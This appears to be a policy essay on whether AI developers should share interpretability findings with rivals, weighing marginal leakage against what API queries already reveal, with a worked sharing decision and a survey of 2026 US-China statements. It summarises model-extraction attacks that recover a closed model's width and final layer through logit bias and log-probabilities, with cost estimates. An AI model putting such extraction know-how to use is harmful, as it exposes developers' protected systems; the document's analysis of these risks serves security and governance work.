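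An evaluator can still run the regression if the weights stay on a server, because it requires only the activations and logits that the server returns. A developer could limit the number of activations it releases. With 1,000 hidden vectors from a model of width 4,096, each row of $W$ would still have 3,096 undetermined dimensions. But 1,000 vectors cover only about 750 words, too little text for many evaluations.

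A short evaluation period would not help much either. Charnock and colleagues report that two evaluators had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and collecting 4,096 hidden vectors would take far less time than that.

Running the analysis on the developer's servers and returning only the result would be safer. In the politics example, the auditor needs only a single percentage, the accuracy with which a classifier can tell the two groups of users apart. The developer would need to be careful with interfaces that return a separate score for each activation. If the evaluator can choose the direction that the score measures, 4,096 well-chosen directions are enough to reconstruct the whole vector. Someone therefore has to review unusual requests, and Casper and colleagues propose letting developers object to a request and have a third party decide.

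The table compares the five kinds of disclosure from the point of view of a rival that already has query access.

| Disclosure | What it reveals about the model | Could queries supply it? | What queries leave out | Use in combination with query results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method without model data | Nothing | Nothing to supply | Know-how for the rival's own models | None |
| Feature descriptions and attribution graphs, closed model | Likely internal steps on particular prompts | Behaviour yes, often for cents; internal steps no | Evidence from inside the model | Suggests prompts to test |
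| Sparse autoencoder, open-weight model | Nothing secret | Not needed, since the weights are free to download | Saved computing and labelling work | None |
| Dictionary vectors, closed model | Width and internal directions | Width for $200–800 (gpt-3.5-turbo, early 2024); directions no | The model's own coordinates | With enough token effects, could turn $WG$ into $W$ |
| Live activations or gradients, closed model | Internal states; with logits, the exact final layer | Final layer up to $G$ for an estimated $2,000–8,000 (gpt-3.5-turbo, early 2024); inner states no | $G$, and any matrix with both sides visible | Activations and logits together give $W$ |

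## Whether low added leakage justifies sharing with a rival

If a rival could learn nearly everything in a disclosure from the API anyway, sending it the disclosure may look harmless. Written out in full, the reasoning has five premises:

1. The rival can make the necessary queries.
2. The queries yield the same information as the disclosure.
3. The disclosure adds little even when the rival combines it with everything else it knows.
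4. The query channel will stay open.
5. Only added harm counts against sharing.

The five premises together imply that the developer may share. Each holds for some rivals and some disclosures, but the conclusion follows only if all five hold in the same case.

### Rivals that have to evade a ban

A paying customer can make the queries. It is less clear whether a company that the provider refuses to serve can. According to Anthropic, its regional ban didn't shut out the Chinese laboratories it accused, but they had to pay for accounts, disguise their traffic and risk a public accusation.

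Even a small fact can cost a rival a lot to extract through an API. On an API that offers a logit bias without log-probabilities, finding a width of 4,096 takes about 62 million calls. Suppose the provider bans each account after 1,000 requests and a new account costs $5. The rival then needs 62,000 accounts, which cost $310,000 before token charges. Announcing the width would save the rival that money. It would also let the rival avoid revealing its interest in the final layer, which the provider could infer from millions of requests with unusual logit biases but not from someone downloading a paper.

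The best reply is that a ban only changes the price, which the marginal leakage formula can already take into account, so a developer should use the price this particular rival would pay. The ban hardly changes the price of getting the model's answer to the Dallas prompt, because one reseller account is enough, but it greatly raises the price of learning the width.

The added leakage also depends on who reads the disclosure. If the developer sends its findings to one laboratory, it can estimate what that laboratory would gain, allowing for the chance that the findings spread further. A publication reaches every competitor, so the developer has to consider the reader who gains most. That reader may be a start-up barred from the API, which the developer had never thought about, rather than the large rival it was worried about.

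### What a capable state may already know

A disclosure can be more informative than queries about the same fact. Finlayson and colleagues could only estimate the width of gpt-3.5-turbo from queries, whereas an announcement by OpenAI would settle it. Published attacks don't offer even an uncertain estimate of the internal steps that interpretability reports describe.

But published attacks set only a lower bound on what a rival can do. Carlini and colleagues had the idea for their attack four years before they published it, and they took another team's independent discovery as evidence that malicious actors would probably have found the weakness even if no one had reported it. A state may have better attacks that it has never published, and it can also recruit employees or break into servers. If it has already stolen the weights, a dictionary of features reveals nothing secret to it. The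 marginal leakage to such a state is therefore smaller than an estimate based on published attacks.

The developer can only guess how much the state's existing knowledge reduces the leakage. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the state already knows a fact, the expected leakage is 60% of the original estimate. A developer that assumed the state knew everything could justify releasing anything, including the weights.

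A rival's secret knowledge can also make a disclosure more useful to it. For instance, published feature effects would be most useful to a rival that had already extracted the scrambled final layer, and a state may have done that without anyone knowing.

### Closing an API and recalling a publication

A developer can remove an API setting it regrets, as OpenAI and Google did in 2024, but taking a publication off its website leaves existing copies in circulation.

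If there is a 30% chance that the developer will restrict its API within a year, and a 50% chance that the rival would not have extracted a certain fact by then, publishing the fact today has a 15% chance of giving the rival information it would not otherwise have got. An estimate that assumes the API will stay as it is today leaves out this risk.

Restricting an API does not undo past extraction either. Finlayson and colleagues point out that someone who has recovered a model's final layer can publish it, and others can then use it to extract complete outputs more cheaply. Leaks through queries can therefore be permanent too, but they include only what someone has collected.

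A defender of sharing can argue that a rival has presumably already bought any fact it values far above the query price. If it hasn't, the fact is probably worth less to the rival than that price, so giving it away does little damage.

This reply is weak because nobody knows how useful a fact will be later. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate use for the final layer, but other researchers have shown that it can help determine whether a text was in a model's training data. A rival that had no reason to spend $8,000 on the layer in early 2024 might want it now and find the API no longer supplies it.

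The channel may also stay open longer than developers would like. Carlini and colleagues expected logits to be difficult to hide completely in the long run, because customers want them and attackers can infer them in other ways. OpenAI's documentation still listed log-probabilities and a logit bias in November 2026.

Waiting to share is often a reasonable compromise. Facts about a model lose value as it ages, and Carlini and colleagues published the widths of ada and babbage after OpenAI retired them. Waiting works less well if the next model reuses the same weights. It also delays any safety benefit, and other developers may need to know about a dangerous flaw while their own models still have it.

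Controlled access is another compromise. Charnock and colleagues recommend expiring accounts, which would end outside evaluators' access after the evaluation, though they would still remember what they learned.

### Ten disclosures that each add 5%

A rival's existing knowledge may include things the same developer disclosed earlier. Suppose a developer publishes ten interpretability findings over two years, and each makes a rival's effort to copy its models 5% more productive. Before each release, a reviewer compares the rival with and without the new finding, gets 5%, and approves it because the company's limit is 10%. After the tenth release, the rival's productivity has grown by a factor of

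$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63,$$

an increase of 63%.

| Release | Increase over the previous release | Increase since before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 62.9% |

The reviewer's arithmetic was correct, but each review counted the earlier releases as part of the rival's background knowledge, the $K$ in the marginal leakage formula, so they cancelled out of the comparison. Total leakage measured from the start would have exceeded the limit by the second release.

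The 63% figure assumes that the gains multiply. If they added up instead, the total would be 50%, and if the findings overlapped, it would be lower still. But two findings can also be valuable only in combination. The first would then score zero, and all the leakage would appear to come from the second.

Similar worries arise when developers assess the dangers of whole models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies use inconsistent baselines. A developer might compare a new model with a world that has no modern AI, or with the riskiest models already available. If every developer compares only with available models, each new model can look only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

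Other companies' behaviour can also shift the baseline. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some safety frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that companies could each behave recklessly partly because they expect the others to. Similarly, two developers could each keep leaking information because they count the other's leaks as part of the baseline.

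The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, contrasts marginal assessments with standards fixed at one point in time. A fixed baseline would expose accumulated leakage, but it would also count what a rival learned elsewhere. Comparing the rival's knowledge in 2028 with its knowledge in 2026, for example, would include what it learned from open models and other people's research. It is better to ask what the rival would know in 2028 if the developer had disclosed nothing since 2026. The developer can only answer that if it keeps a record of its releases and assesses them together.

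### Whether only added harm counts

Some people reject marginal reasoning altogether. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems. The post imagines a biology laboratory careless enough to have a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Other careless laboratories would clearly not excuse this one.

But marginal reasoning, done properly, would not excuse it either, because the laboratory adds roughly its full 1% however many others there are. Leaked facts are different, since a rival that already knows a model's width gains nothing from a second source.

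The objection is stronger against the way institutions use marginal risk. In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, its author says the post is aimed at institutions adopting the concept and using it to justify unacceptable risks. Stating an increase as a percentage is one way to make such a risk look acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a disclosure that saves a rival 5% is worth $40 on an $800 extraction but $5 million on a $100 million training programme.

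Marginal leakage does not include general insight that helps the rival's own research, so the decision to share also depends on whether the developer counts that help as harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives an example. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. The instruction helps evaluators measure the most a model can do, but it also improves the model, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. An evaluator who had shared this tip with a rival would have helped the rival's products without leaking anything about any model.

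Interpretability can produce similar insights, such as the training technique that grew out of the Jacobian lens. The baseline for these insights is the published literature and the rival's own research, not the API. If the rival would have discovered an insight in six months, disclosing it lets the rival use it six months earlier.

The developer may want its rivals to have a technique that makes their models safer. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also improve performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. They distinguish between advances that move the whole field forward and those that mainly help a rival catch up. A technique the developer already uses belongs to the second group, because the developer gains nothing new by sharing it.

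Low added leakage also weakens the case for sharing, because a disclosure that tells the rival nothing new can't do much for the safety of the rival's models. The developer can avoid this problem by measuring harm and benefit against different goals. For example, the finding about how Haiku adds gave outsiders reason not to trust a model's account of its own reasoning, without giving competitors much ability they lacked.

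That is probably the best kind of finding to share. But the developer is then arguing that the rival can't do much damage with it, rather than that the rival could have learned it anyway. A low query price is no evidence that the damage would be small.

### What researchers and developers have said

Finlayson and colleagues are the most relaxed about leakage. They prefer to see extractable information as a feature that providers may choose to keep, because it lets customers check which model they are getting. They add that providers can use this information as a signature to establish a model's identity and protect their product. In their view, a closed API may give a provider "a false sense of security" about its secrets.

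Carlini and colleagues are more cautious. They sent advance copies of their paper to every company that might be affected and made sure defences were in place before they published. They left open whether stealing a layer is a bigger threat than distillation. If it isn't, a developer that keeps its model's width secret while selling millions of answers is protecting the less valuable asset.

The same order of disclosure would suit interpretability findings that expose a weakness, such as why a jailbreak works. The finder can tell the affected developers first, give them time to respond, and then publish.

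Developers have mostly kept such facts secret. As Carlini and colleagues note, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training method, and companies often cite competition and safety as reasons for such secrecy. OpenAI also asked for the widths of the gpt-3.5-turbo models to be withheld, although a customer could have measured one for $800. OpenAI was making that measurement harder, and a published width would have remained available after the change.

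Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of safety research cooperation between geopolitical rivals, mainly the United States and China. Joint research could advance potentially harmful AI capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information about strategic technology, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage, such as putting a backdoor in shared software.

"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" compares four areas of work and finds that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are less challenging to cooperate on than shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can be restricted to agreed claims, as under the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of a set resolution. A developer could likewise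 answer an agreed question about its model without handing over the activations behind the answer.

They do not assess interpretability separately. Their closest discussion is under infrastructure, where they cite a software package for studying the internals of open-weight models. They write that such software could help a rival improve its models but may add little because so much already exists. The same reasoning applies to a sparse autoencoder for an open-weight model, but not to feature vectors from a closed model, which have no public substitute. They also do not set out to investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a low-risk area may not be worth cooperating on.

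The United States set an encouraging precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that more complex nuclear safety technologies required closer cooperation and much more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. In this respect, a written interpretability method is like the early devices, while live activations are more like the complex ones.

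### Statements from 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in May, is the broadest 2026 statement in favour of sharing. It states that nations and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety information even when they see themselves as competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Its contributors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Huawei and several government safety institutes, but it is a research agenda, not their employers' official policy. It also exempts sensitive intellectual property, which would probably include a closed model's feature vectors and activations.

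The American and Chinese governments have agreed to less. After a summit in late September, they planned further talks and a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share America's technological lead with China. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how it protects sensitive information. On 20 November, Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", but China's short record of their meeting adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

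US-China AI talks can leak information in both directions. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for what they reveal about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably value them for what they reveal about the United States. Neither side can rely on getting much in return. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* suggests, based on China's conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, that China would withhold information about a major AI security incident.

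*The Closing Window* (2026) favours an exchange of information between the two countries, including the locations of major data centres and updates on internal AI capabilities. Neither government could get this information from an API, so only the benefit could justify the exchange. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that participants in any sharing scheme agree beforehand on what will be shared, who may see it and what they may use it for.

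Competing American laboratories have found even modest exchanges difficult. According to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Customers can already query a public model, so the tests would presumably have leaked very little. None of these statements commits a government or a laboratory to sharing interpretability findings with a rival.

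### A worked decision

The developer has studied how its closed model answers geography questions and can now decide what to send the rival laboratory. The figures are invented.

The benefit of sharing is an independent check. The developer uses the same tracing method in its safety tests and wants to know whether it works on other models. The rival has an interpretability team and has promised to try the method on its own model and report the results. A contractor would charge $60,000 for a comparable check.

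The baseline is what the rival can learn on 1 December 2026. The rival is an ordinary customer, and no sanctions or export controls apply to it. The API returns text and the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. Until March, it also accepted a logit bias, and the developer doesn't know whether the rival used the logit bias to extract the final layer.

The proposed package contains feature descriptions, attribution graphs for 50 prompts, the feature vectors, and each feature's numerical effect on a list of tokens. The method is already public, and the rival can get the model's answers to the 50 prompts for a few cents.

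The graphs show internal steps that the rival could not have confirmed through queries, but the rival's own model can already name state capitals. The developer estimates a 2% chance that it has overlooked some commercial use for the descriptions and graphs, and a $500,000 loss if it has. The expected loss is $10,000, well below the $60,000 benefit. Sharing would remain worthwhile until the chance of an overlooked use reached 12%.

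Sharing the vectors is harder to justify. If the rival did not extract the final layer before March, the vectors would reveal a width that it can no longer measure. If the rival did extract the layer, it already knows the width, but the vectors and token effects together could help it unscramble its copy of the layer. The vectors also would not help with the check, because the rival's model uses different internal coordinates. The developer therefore removes the vectors and the numerical effects and shares the rest.

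The developer then checks its record, which lists two earlier releases about the same model with expected losses of $15,000 each. This package brings the total since January to $40,000, under the developer's limit of $45,000. The developer also finds nothing in the three releases that becomes more useful in combination. It can send this package, but another with the same expected loss would exceed the limit.

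If the developer published the package and ten competitors could each cause the same expected loss, the total would be $100,000, more than the check is worth. The developer therefore sends the package privately to the rival, which agrees not to pass it on.

The decision also depends on whether the rival can keep its promise. If the rival had no interpretability team, it could not carry out the check, and the developer would be accepting an expected loss of $10,000 for nothing.
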